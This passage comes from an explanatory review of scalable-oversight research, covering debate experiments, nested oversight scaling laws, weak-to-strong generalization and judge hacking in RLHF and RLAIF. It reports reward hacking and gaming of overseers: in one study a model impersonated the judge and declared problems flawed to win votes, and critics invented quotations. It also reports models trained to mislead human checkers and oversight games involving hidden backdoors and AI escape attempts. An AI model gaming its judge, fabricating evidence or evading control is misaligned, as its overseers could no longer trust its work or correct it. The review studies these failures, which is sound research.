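Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight AI models. Before reading the debates, the models chose the true statement 68% to 93% of the time, probably because their training text covered these subjects.

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and three other commercial models changed little. All three small open models became less accurate, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

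Much of the small models' trouble came from their tendency to favour whichever debater they read first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, but only 27.3% when it came second. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar difference. The researchers presented each debate in both orders. If they had used only one, Gemma could have looked like either a decent judge or a terrible one.

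Since the models could already answer so many of the questions, the researchers also tried instructing them to hold a true or a false belief about each subject. Sonnet's answers moved slightly towards the assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, although neither change was significant by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself much more, and its accuracy across both kinds of belief rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

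The prompt told the model to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise its view if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. A model following that prompt isn't really like a mistaken person. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have treated these instructions as contradictory, so some of the results may reflect how each model follows instructions.

They offer another tentative explanation, based partly on Kenton's results, that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. Sonnet may be too close to Opus 4.5 in ability to benefit, and Gemma may be too weak to follow the arguments. But they assume that the gap between judge and debaters is largest for people, who did benefit. The explanation could still hold if people follow arguments better than Gemma does, but then a single scale of ability from weak to strong no longer predicts who will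 benefit.

### Can a weaker model stand in for a person?

Researchers use model judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from models, about 150 times as many as from people. If models and people responded to debate the same way, researchers could do most of their work without human participants.

The paper's title says that people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models, meaning those weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, don't. Debates lowered Sonnet's accuracy to about 79% and raised people's to 57.6%, so the models weren't worse judges than people but had different weaknesses.

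A person who has never read about exascale computing lacks facts that a debater can supply. A model that has read about it already has most of the facts, but may favour the first argument or stop checking when a critic appears. Replacing the person with the model therefore changes the problem that debate has to solve. Debate may help the person even if it fails to help the model, and any help it gives the model may come from fixing a fault that the person doesn't have.

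Model judges also differ a lot from one another. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's prompt by removing instructions to be sceptical and verify everything, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all four conditions, partly because that judge began to format its verdicts badly. Since researchers who tested only one of these judges would have been wrong about the other, it would be risky to generalise from either to people.

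Models have been better substitutes for human judges in experiments with hidden texts. In the study by Khan and colleagues, debate helped human and model judges equally. Hiding a story puts a person and a model in nearly the same position, because neither has access to its contents. Researchers can't easily match the two on public facts or reasoning skills, since they can't remove what a model has learned about nuclear fusion or make long calculations as hard for it as they are for a person.

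Groups of human judges may also behave differently from groups of model judges. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident answers. Their combined accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups of three copies of Sonnet went from 52.5% to 55.3%, which wasn't a significant change. The comparison is a little unfair to Sonnet because, in half its groups, the researchers had given most of the copies a false belief. But copies of one model would probably share some mistakes even without such instructions, so voting would probably help them less than it helps people.

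Model judges are still useful for exploring many versions of a method cheaply. Researchers could use them to compare dozens of formats, then test the best and worst with people to see whether the ranking holds. A few hundred human judgements might be enough if the differences were large. Without this test on people, an experiment with model judges is weak evidence about human oversight.

Such an experiment can still be strong evidence about oversight by models. Elasky and colleagues designed theirs with RLAIF in mind, so the gpt-oss judge isn't a stand-in for a person. A developer who planned to use that model as an overseer would learn something important from seeing it approve a faulty program after a critic had named the input that broke the program.

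### What the answer key allows and hides

In all three experiments, the researchers had an answer key. They used it to score the judges, and could also use it to detect when a critic was no better than the judge it was supposed to help. Nobody could have learned this from the transcripts alone, because a judge can sound just as sure when it is wrong.

Testing the usable-advantage condition also requires an answer key. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to label a small sample of the work they want to supervise and measure whether the critic beats the judge on it. For contest programs, hidden tests can supply the labels. If nobody can tell which answers in the sample are right, developers would have to measure the critic's advantage on easier work and assume that it persists on the work they can't check.

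Requiring a good answer key also limits the choice of tasks. Elasky and colleagues rejected most of the question sets they considered, either because models had nearly mastered them or because the labels were unreliable. They also tried mathematics problems whose answer key gives only the final number. In one debate, the proposer gave the right number, but its argument depended on a claim that the critic accepted without verifying. If the judge had then approved the answer, it would have counted as a success even though nobody had checked the most important step.

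The answer key itself may be wrong. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, debate appeared to make judges much worse at catching wrong programs. They accepted 90% of them after debates, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this result to faults in the tasks. One task described a series with one value for each day in a date range, including the first and last, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values, but the tests required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the tests marked them as failures. In a later review, an AI evaluator flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

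Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from sources they considered reliable, but no specialists checked the statements. They counted as true the claim that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a bioengineer might want to qualify. A participant who doubted it for that reason would have been counted as holding a mistaken belief.

People can find and correct errors like these because they can answer the questions themselves. Anyone can count the days from 1 to 10 January and see that the judge was right and the tests were wrong. If a judge and an answer key disagreed about work that nobody understood, rereading the question wouldn't show which was right.

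## Can results be extended step by step to wider gaps?

Perhaps nobody will have to judge work far beyond their own ability. If people can oversee a system slightly more capable than themselves and come to trust it, that system could help them oversee a slightly more capable one, which could then oversee the next. Each overseer would face only a small gap, even if the last system is far more capable than the people who started the chain.

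Researchers often call this idea bootstrapping. It assumes that a method that works across one small gap will also work across the next. If that is right, today's experiments are much more valuable, because researchers only have to find a method that works across a small gap and keeps working when repeated, without reproducing the gap between a person and a superhuman system.

The step-by-step argument depends on small steps, errors that don't accumulate, and a trustworthy first overseer. Developers can partly control the size of the steps by training intermediate models, though each one takes time and money. But a model that is only slightly better overall may be much better at one task, such as hiding a fault in a program. There may also be reasons to expect a sudden change around human level.

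Errors can accumulate even if every step looks like a success. Suppose each overseer approves a successor that exaggerates slightly more than the overseer does, because the difference is too small to notice. After twenty generations, the exaggeration could be severe.

The first overseer in the chain can be a person or a model whose work people can check. If people rely on a model's help to check that work, they face Krueger's chicken-and-egg problem at the first step.

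### Ratings for overseers and systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this argument. They treated oversight as a game that the system wins by getting away with something and the overseer wins by preventing it. Language models played both roles against one another, and each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win:

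P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

O is the overseer's rating and S is the system's. If both are 1,000, the overseer wins half the time. If the system's rating rises to 1,100, the overseer's chance of winning falls to 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or about 36%. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, rise in a straight line, and flatten again once more capability no longer improved its play. They found roughly this pattern in a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy.

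"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" applied the method to four games that are more like oversight. In Debate, the overseer judges an argument between two models. In Mafia, the players try to work out through discussion which of them is secretly working against the group. In Backdoor Code, the overseer tries to find a fault that another model has deliberately hidden in a program. In Wargames, a third model tells a story in which an AI tries to escape from its developer and a monitor tries to stop it.

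### Splitting the gap

Suppose a system's general rating is 400 points above its overseer's. The overseer could oversee it directly, or could first oversee a system 200 points above itself, which would then oversee the target. Engels and colleagues call this step-by-step approach nested scalable oversight. Because every step has to succeed, they multiply the chances of success at each step and look for the number of steps that gives the highest overall chance.

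Splitting a gap into more steps can make oversight less likely to succeed. Suppose a model's rating in the game rises point for point with its general rating, whether it plays the overseer or the system being overseen, and that the two sides have equal chances when their general ability is equal. A single 400-point step then succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each, so both succeed only 6% of the time.

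If the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability, covering the gap in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 56%.

Splitting the gap into smaller steps reduces the risk that comes from the gap, but each step would carry some risk even if the overseer and the system were equally able. This remaining risk is 50% per step in the even game and 9% with the 400-point advantage, so even with that advantage a long chain of tiny steps would almost certainly fail somewhere. In this version of the model, the best step is never much smaller than about 170 points, however large the overseer's advantage. The continuity argument therefore depends both on small steps and on a task that favours overseers over systems of the same ability.

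The table shows how ratings in the four games changed as models became more capable. It also gives the estimated chance of successfully overseeing a system across a 400-point gap with the best number of steps.

| Game | Overseers' ratings | Systems' ratings | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | rise | about level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | rise faster than systems' | rise | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | nearly level | rise steeply | 10.0% |
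| Wargames | rise | about level | 9.4% |

The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens, and even the best is far from the standards that other dangerous technologies must meet. Engels and colleagues mention the American requirement that a nuclear reactor have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

Debate's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's estimated success rate is only 1.7 percentage points above chance, and it levels off near 50% for wider gaps because the judge can still guess.

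### Can the curves be extended?

The models in these experiments had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the measured data. They also depend on ratings never leveling off, although ratings did level off in the counting game. If overseers stopped improving before systems did, the true success rates would be lower than estimated.

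The lines might also bend for reasons specific to each game. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at producing a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect. That improvement has to stop once nearly every model can produce a working fault. After that, a system could improve only by hiding faults better, and the measured line doesn't show how quickly that would happen.

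In Wargames, stronger models didn't escape more often, possibly because all the models tried similar strategies. But the escapes happened only in a story, and another language model judged whether the system had escaped. Engels and colleagues point out that a model able to describe a clever plan may not be able to carry it out.

The debate results come from four sets of 20 questions, and on one set the ratings hardly changed with ability. A single line for debate can also hide large differences between models. Elasky and colleagues found that debate gave no detectable benefit in two of their five pairs.

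A deeper problem is that the gap is measured in Chatbot Arena ratings, which depend on people choosing the better answer. If two systems are both more capable than the voters, people may rate them about equally even though one is far more capable than the other, or may prefer whichever is more persuasive. The ratings therefore become unreliable at about the point where the continuity argument most depends on them.

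The curves are probably more useful for comparing methods than for forecasting. Developers already have reason to doubt a method that gets worse as the gap widens among today's models. If a method holds up, they know only that it works across the gaps they tested. The researchers also only instructed the models to deceive, because many were proprietary and outsiders couldn't retrain them. Training might make a system better at deceiving.

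### How a small error rate compounds

Suppose each step has a 5% chance of failing, whatever happened at the others. The chance that ten steps all succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Here is the same calculation for other error rates and longer or shorter chains:

| Chance that a step fails | 3 steps succeed | 10 steps succeed | 30 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
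| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

For a ten-step chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.5% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 600 trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that a step meets that standard.

Debate experiments measure how often a judge gets a single question wrong, and nobody knows how to convert that rate into the chance that a step fails. Khan's human judges were wrong after 12% of debates. If such mistakes are scattered at random, a system trained on thousands of verdicts may still learn the right lesson. But an overseer who is right 99.9% of the time could approve a dangerous system if the remaining 0.1% includes the one act of sabotage that matters.

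Failures may not be independent either. If every overseer in the chain has the same blind spot, they will tend to fail or succeed together. In the extreme case, where one shared fault either ruins every step or ruins none, a 5% chance of that fault gives the whole chain a 95% chance of success. That is much better than 60%, but adding a second overseer with the same blind spot gives no extra protection.

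Dependence between steps can also make a chain much less reliable. A system may pass its test but be a slightly poorer overseer than the one before, which makes failure at the next step more likely. If the chance of failure doubles at each step, from 5% to 10%, 20% and 40%, all four steps succeed only 41% of the time, compared with 81% at a constant 5%. But a more capable overseer might notice and correct an inherited fault. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could compound errors or reduce them. They measured only single steps, so their results can't show which is more likely.

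They also used this arithmetic to calculate how risk accumulates over time. If developers have to repeat the whole process every year, with a 5% chance of permanent failure each time, their chance of still being in control falls below half after about fourteen years.

### When a small model teaches a large one

OpenAI had already tested a chain of this kind, using training instead of games. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small model in place of the human overseer and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system.

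They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They then trained the large model on those labels. To find out what the large model could do with good supervision, they trained another copy on the correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

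The teacher's score is what the small model gets. The student's score is what the large model gets after training on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is what the large model gets after training on correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher's answers would also score 60%, so it would recover none of the gap.

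A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot from its initial training on text. The labels only have to indicate the task, not teach the subject. The teacher's mistakes may also be harder to learn than the task itself.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest teacher, the largest student typically recovered about 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even those that contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of small gaps but almost nothing when the teacher was very weak.

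The worst results came from training models to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Reward models perform this task in RLHF, so it is the closest of the three to real oversight. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested whether a wide gap can be crossed in smaller steps. On chess puzzles, a small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on up to the largest model. With two intermediate models, the final student did better than when the smallest model taught it directly. But in preliminary experiments, the same approach helped only a little on language questions and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

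Intermediate steps help when students learn much better across small gaps than large ones, as they did in chess. On preferences, students rarely recovered more than 20% of even a small gap, so intermediate steps could add little. A developer would therefore need to know that a method works well across a small gap on the particular task before relying on a chain of such steps.

### Did the students copy their teachers' mistakes?

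Students trained in the basic way copied some of their teachers' errors, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. On the preference task, when the gap between student and teacher was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned these errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have helped, but the researchers could identify that moment only by looking at the correct answers.

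Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which gives some hope that errors needn't accumulate. But Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic, partly because systems trained on human writing will probably become very good at predicting what people think. Such a system may imitate its human supervisors' errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. This matters most at the start of the chain, where the overseer is human.

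The other reason is that the large models' initial training data may already have included much of the tested knowledge, such as questions and answers on internet forums. Superhuman knowledge won't be in that data, because no person has written it down, and it may be harder to draw out of a system. The researchers partly addressed this by having a much weaker image model from 2012 supervise one that had been trained without any labels. The student still did significantly better than its teacher. They also suggested repeating their work with schoolchildren supervising the strongest models, to test whether human errors resemble a small model's.

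### Later attempts to close the gap

Theoretical work has since traced much of the limit to the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on how well a student can do. They imply that the teacher must be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. The student must also stop training before it fits the teacher's errors. If the first overseer is poor, we therefore can't rely on more capable students to make up for its faults.

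*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model criticise the strong model's answers instead of labelling them. The strong model learns from the criticism, then writes new answers for the weak model to criticise. On tests of reasoning and alignment, the strong model improved over successive rounds. The same weak model oversees every round, so errors don't pass down a chain of overseers. But the weak model has to keep finding useful criticisms as the answers get better.

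*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the largest improvement on Burns's measure. Two researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods for predicting which chat answers people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of AI agents, given the same problem, found a method that recovered 97%. The teacher and student models were both small, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively.

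On other tasks, the method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents' second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made results worse in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, the score rose by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to draw out what the large model already knew. They tried only one method and scored it in a simple way, so a better attempt might succeed. For now, though, a large gain on small models is poor evidence that the same method will work on a large one.

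The search also depended on an answer key. The agents could submit unlimited attempts, which were scored against correct answers they couldn't see. A developer whose task had no known answers would have no such score, and might not be able to tell the method that helped in coding from the one that did harm.

### Can people check a system without knowing the answers?

Specialists can sometimes provide a partial substitute for the missing key. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. Their method picks one of the possible answers at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is right. If she rules it out, they check whether the system avoided it. They can then estimate the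 system's accuracy:

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose each question has K options, a specialist rules out one wrong option, and q is the share of questions on which the system avoids that option. The system's estimated accuracy is then (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and a q of 90%, this is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Ruling out one option is less informative than giving the correct answer, so at this accuracy the researchers would need nearly four times as many judgements of the first kind to get an equally precise estimate.

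People could use this method to measure how reliable the first overseer is on some questions that are too broad for any one person. But it works only for multiple-choice questions, and each option needs a specialist who can confidently judge it. Further up the chain, human specialists might no longer be able to rule out any of the options. A model would then have to replace them, and someone would have to check the model's judgements.

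## What changes when a system is trained to satisfy its overseer?

In most of the judge experiments described so far, the researchers did not train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. They showed the judge answers or arguments and counted the judge's mistakes. RLHF and RLAIF also train the system on the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

Suppose a judge does very well on a test, approving only 1% of the wrong answers she sees. A system then writes 100 answers to a question it can't solve and submits the one she rates highest. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 fools her is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is over 99%. She is still only 1% likely to approve any given wrong answer, but the system has searched for the ones she gets wrong.

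Reinforcement learning makes the approved kind of answer more likely next time, which picking the best of many attempts does not do. A trick that won approval once in a hundred attempts can become the system's usual approach, and it may work on other questions too.

Geoffrey Irving gives the example of a Go program that trains only against a weak opponent. If that opponent overlooks threats in the corners, the program will learn reckless attacks there, because they usually win. Its record will look excellent, but it will lose to any strong player who answers the attacks correctly. More training won't help, since every extra game is against the same opponent. A Go programmer can discover the problem by finding a stronger player, but developers have no stronger judge to consult if the overseer is already the best available.

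### Did RLHF teach models to fool people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect with human judges. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to reading questions from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Both tasks had an answer key, which the researchers did not use in the main training runs.

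For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one that predicted people's verdicts on similar arguments and one that predicted votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they watched how participants checked programs. Because participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

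Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
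|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed after training. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, so participants relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, a program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests passed every test the participant wrote. The earlier version passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the participant's first test.

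Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the new programming model. If that result holds, experiments on models deliberately trained to deceive are a poor test of methods for catching deception that training produces unintentionally.

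In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether these results are direct evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs. The training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. Without that information, a model can still learn to sound correct even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

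Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. When they fixed the bugs and used a newer model, training appeared to make the answers much more accurate. They acknowledged that their evidence wasn't comprehensive, and they didn't repeat the programming experiment. That experiment has its own weakness, because it rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, which encourages code that passes only easy tests.

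The rise from 41% to 65% is not a valid measurement of what ordinary RLHF does, and is now mainly of historical interest. The corrected experiment suggests more narrowly that training tends to teach a model either to be right or to seem right, whichever is easier for it.

### What happens when the judge is a model?

The evidence is firmer when the judge is a model. The 2024 debate experiments on nine sets of questions left training to future work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, added it. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

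In the baseline, ordinary RLAIF, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to monitor training. The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

By then the model had found more effective ways to win votes than solving the problem. It wrote comments in its solutions as though it were the judge, declared difficult problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. When training was 30% complete, it impersonated the judge in about 90% of its solutions, and by 60% it did so in almost all of them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial.

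Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and FN and TN the right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of about 0. If a judge reviews 100 solutions, 70 of them right, and accepts 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.69. If the judge accepts 69 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones after the system is trained, the system's approval rate rises from 69% to 93%, but the MCC falls to 0.33. A developer without an answer key would see the approval rate rise but couldn't calculate the MCC.

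Pleasing the judge also seems to have been easier for the model to learn than mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the problems for training, a model rewarded directly from the answer key did much worse on new problems, because it had partly memorised the old ones. The model trained on the judge's votes lost less of its reward on new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect the system's behaviour well beyond those problems.

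Hacks can be subtler than impersonating the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models used as mathematics judges without special preparation are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning, and that the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, which a filter for odd comments would not catch. Problems can also arise when the judge is no weaker than the model being trained. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models trained on their own verdicts, without a reference answer, and found that their answers became more convincing but not more correct.

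None of these systems is superhuman. Researchers could see the judge failing because people can solve the problems. Part of the difficulty of supervising superhuman systems therefore already exists, and researchers can study it without assuming that today's models resemble future ones.

### Training the critic as well

Debate might help because the opponent improves along with the system. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found an early sign of this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained models to win debates about QuALITY passages by having copies of the same model debate each other. Model judges answered more accurately when the debaters had this training. Judges' accuracy did not similarly improve when consultants were trained to persuade a judge with no opponent.

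That experiment assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time and measured whether the judge could pick the right one. It didn't show whether a system trained through debate gives better answers itself, which is what a developer would want.

Kenton and colleagues tested this on their mathematics problems by training a single model both to write solutions and to criticise them. If the judge gave the solution a share r of its votes, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r. The word limit for critiques ranged from 50 to 150, depending on the run.

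With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy on new problems reached 74.7% and remained near that level. Accuracy was 72.6% with ordinary RLAIF and 77.3% with training directly on the answer key. By the measure used in the weak-to-strong experiments, debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between them.

The gain at the peak is only two percentage points, and it is based on four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with the answer key. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't notice the baseline getting worse while its reward kept improving.

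But the debate runs also trained the solver more slowly, which might explain some of the stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. However, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through, and later versions of each player didn't consistently beat earlier ones, so the model had probably stopped improving and wasn't just learning more slowly. A baseline trained at the lower rate would help show how much of the stability came from slower training.

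The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge easier to hack, but a critique helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more. With the critique and reply, the solver was almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single critique.

In the debates that produced this improvement, the critic regularly invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. The solver replied with its own accusations in capital letters.

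In another run, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it occasionally wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. By the end of training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because right answers won more votes. The rewards overrode good instructions too. One prompt told the critic to put truth first and confirm correct solutions, but since it earned votes only by opposing the solver, it ended up nitpicking just as much as a critic told to attack.

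### When the critic learns to fool the judge

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic's responses grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because their length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Their own 150-word limit is too short for explaining some mistakes in mathematics.

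Wells and colleagues had a similar problem in a 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems for a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

Accuracy probably improved while the judge got worse because this kind of training compares several solutions to the same problem. If the critic's overconfident objections leave right solutions with a 5% chance of approval and wrong ones with a 1% chance, the right ones still get more reward on average, so training still favours them. A developer who only wants better solutions might accept a worse judge, but one who wants to rely on its verdicts as a safety check can't.

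According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this is why Wells's team limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. They present their own experiment as more realistic because their model still had mathematics to learn. That could explain some of the difference in results, but the word limits probably explain some of it too.

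It isn't clear that the critic needs to be trained. Kenton and colleagues found that debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that training both sides together was essential. But they also cite an experiment in which Gould and colleagues imitated training by picking the best of many attempts. Having a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. This matters because the theoretical case for debate assumes that both sides play well.

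In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train a related protocol in which an estimator evaluates competing arguments. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Kenton's team asked the judge to vote eight times so that its random mistakes would partly cancel out. But if a judge always believes a critic who writes in bold type, all eight votes will favor that critic.

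Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata studied this problem in a 2026 paper on judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they showed that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. A trick that fools each of three jurors 10% of the time will fool a majority 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time if they all share the same weakness.

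Language models are a long way from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how closely jurors' errors were correlated on a test of model judges. For juries made up of copies of one Qwen3 model, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97. A standard formula gives the number of independent jurors that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

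With a correlation ρ of 0.95, seven jurors are worth 7 / 6.7, or about 1.04, independent jurors. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent jurors would have.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of models that discussed a debate before deciding. Discussion made varied juries more accurate and uniform juries less accurate. In the uniform juries, jurors in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than jurors in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The varied juries mixed both different models and different personal backgrounds that the models were told to adopt, so it is hard to say which kind of variety helped.

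Nobody had trained these debaters against the jury. Such training would reward arguments that exploit any weaknesses the jurors still shared, so a jury that performs well on ordinary debates could still fail against trained debaters. Carro's team recognise this and distinguish average performance from performance against the most misleading arguments a debater could find.

### How hard did these experiments push?

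The amount of training matters because a judge can look reliable until the system finds the judge's weak points. In Kenton's baseline, the solver got better at mathematics before it got worse. With less training, the experiment would have shown only the improvement.

| Experiment | System trained | What is known about the amount of training |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | two models of about 7 billion parameters | 8,525 reading questions or 2,165 programming problems |
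| Wells and colleagues | a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model | about 100 steps of 512 debates each |
| Kenton and colleagues | a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | all parameters trained; length given only as percentages of the run |

Wells's figures come to about 51,000 debates. The 2024 self-play experiment on QuALITY used direct preference optimisation, which typically trains a model on pairs of answers collected beforehand and so gives it less opportunity to discover new tricks than reinforcement learning does.

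Kenton's experiment seems closest to commercial practice because it retrained all of a highly capable model. But AI companies rarely publish enough about their training runs for outsiders to compare the pressure applied, and this paper also omits the number of steps. Nobody can tell from these studies whether a production run would apply ten times as much pressure or a thousand times as much.

If a system can find a judge's weaknesses in a short training run, it will probably find them in a longer run against the same judge too, but a protocol that holds up in a short run might still fail in a longer one.

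### Which finding is more likely to transfer?

The finding that training leads systems to exploit a judge's weaknesses should carry over to superhuman systems better than the finding that debate limits the damage. Exploitation requires only that the judge makes some predictable mistakes and that the system can discover them, which a more capable system should do better. The same failure has appeared with several model judges, and in critics as well as solvers, so it doesn't seem to depend on the details of one experiment.

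It isn't inevitable, though. Chandna's correction shows that a model may become more accurate when it can find the right answers, even if its reward comes from imperfect human preferences. This could be good news for superhuman systems, which would easily find right answers on many tasks where we can't, but only if the overseer recognises those answers. If she rejects a true answer because it looks strange and prefers a familiar mistake, the system's extra ability won't make the true answer more rewarding.

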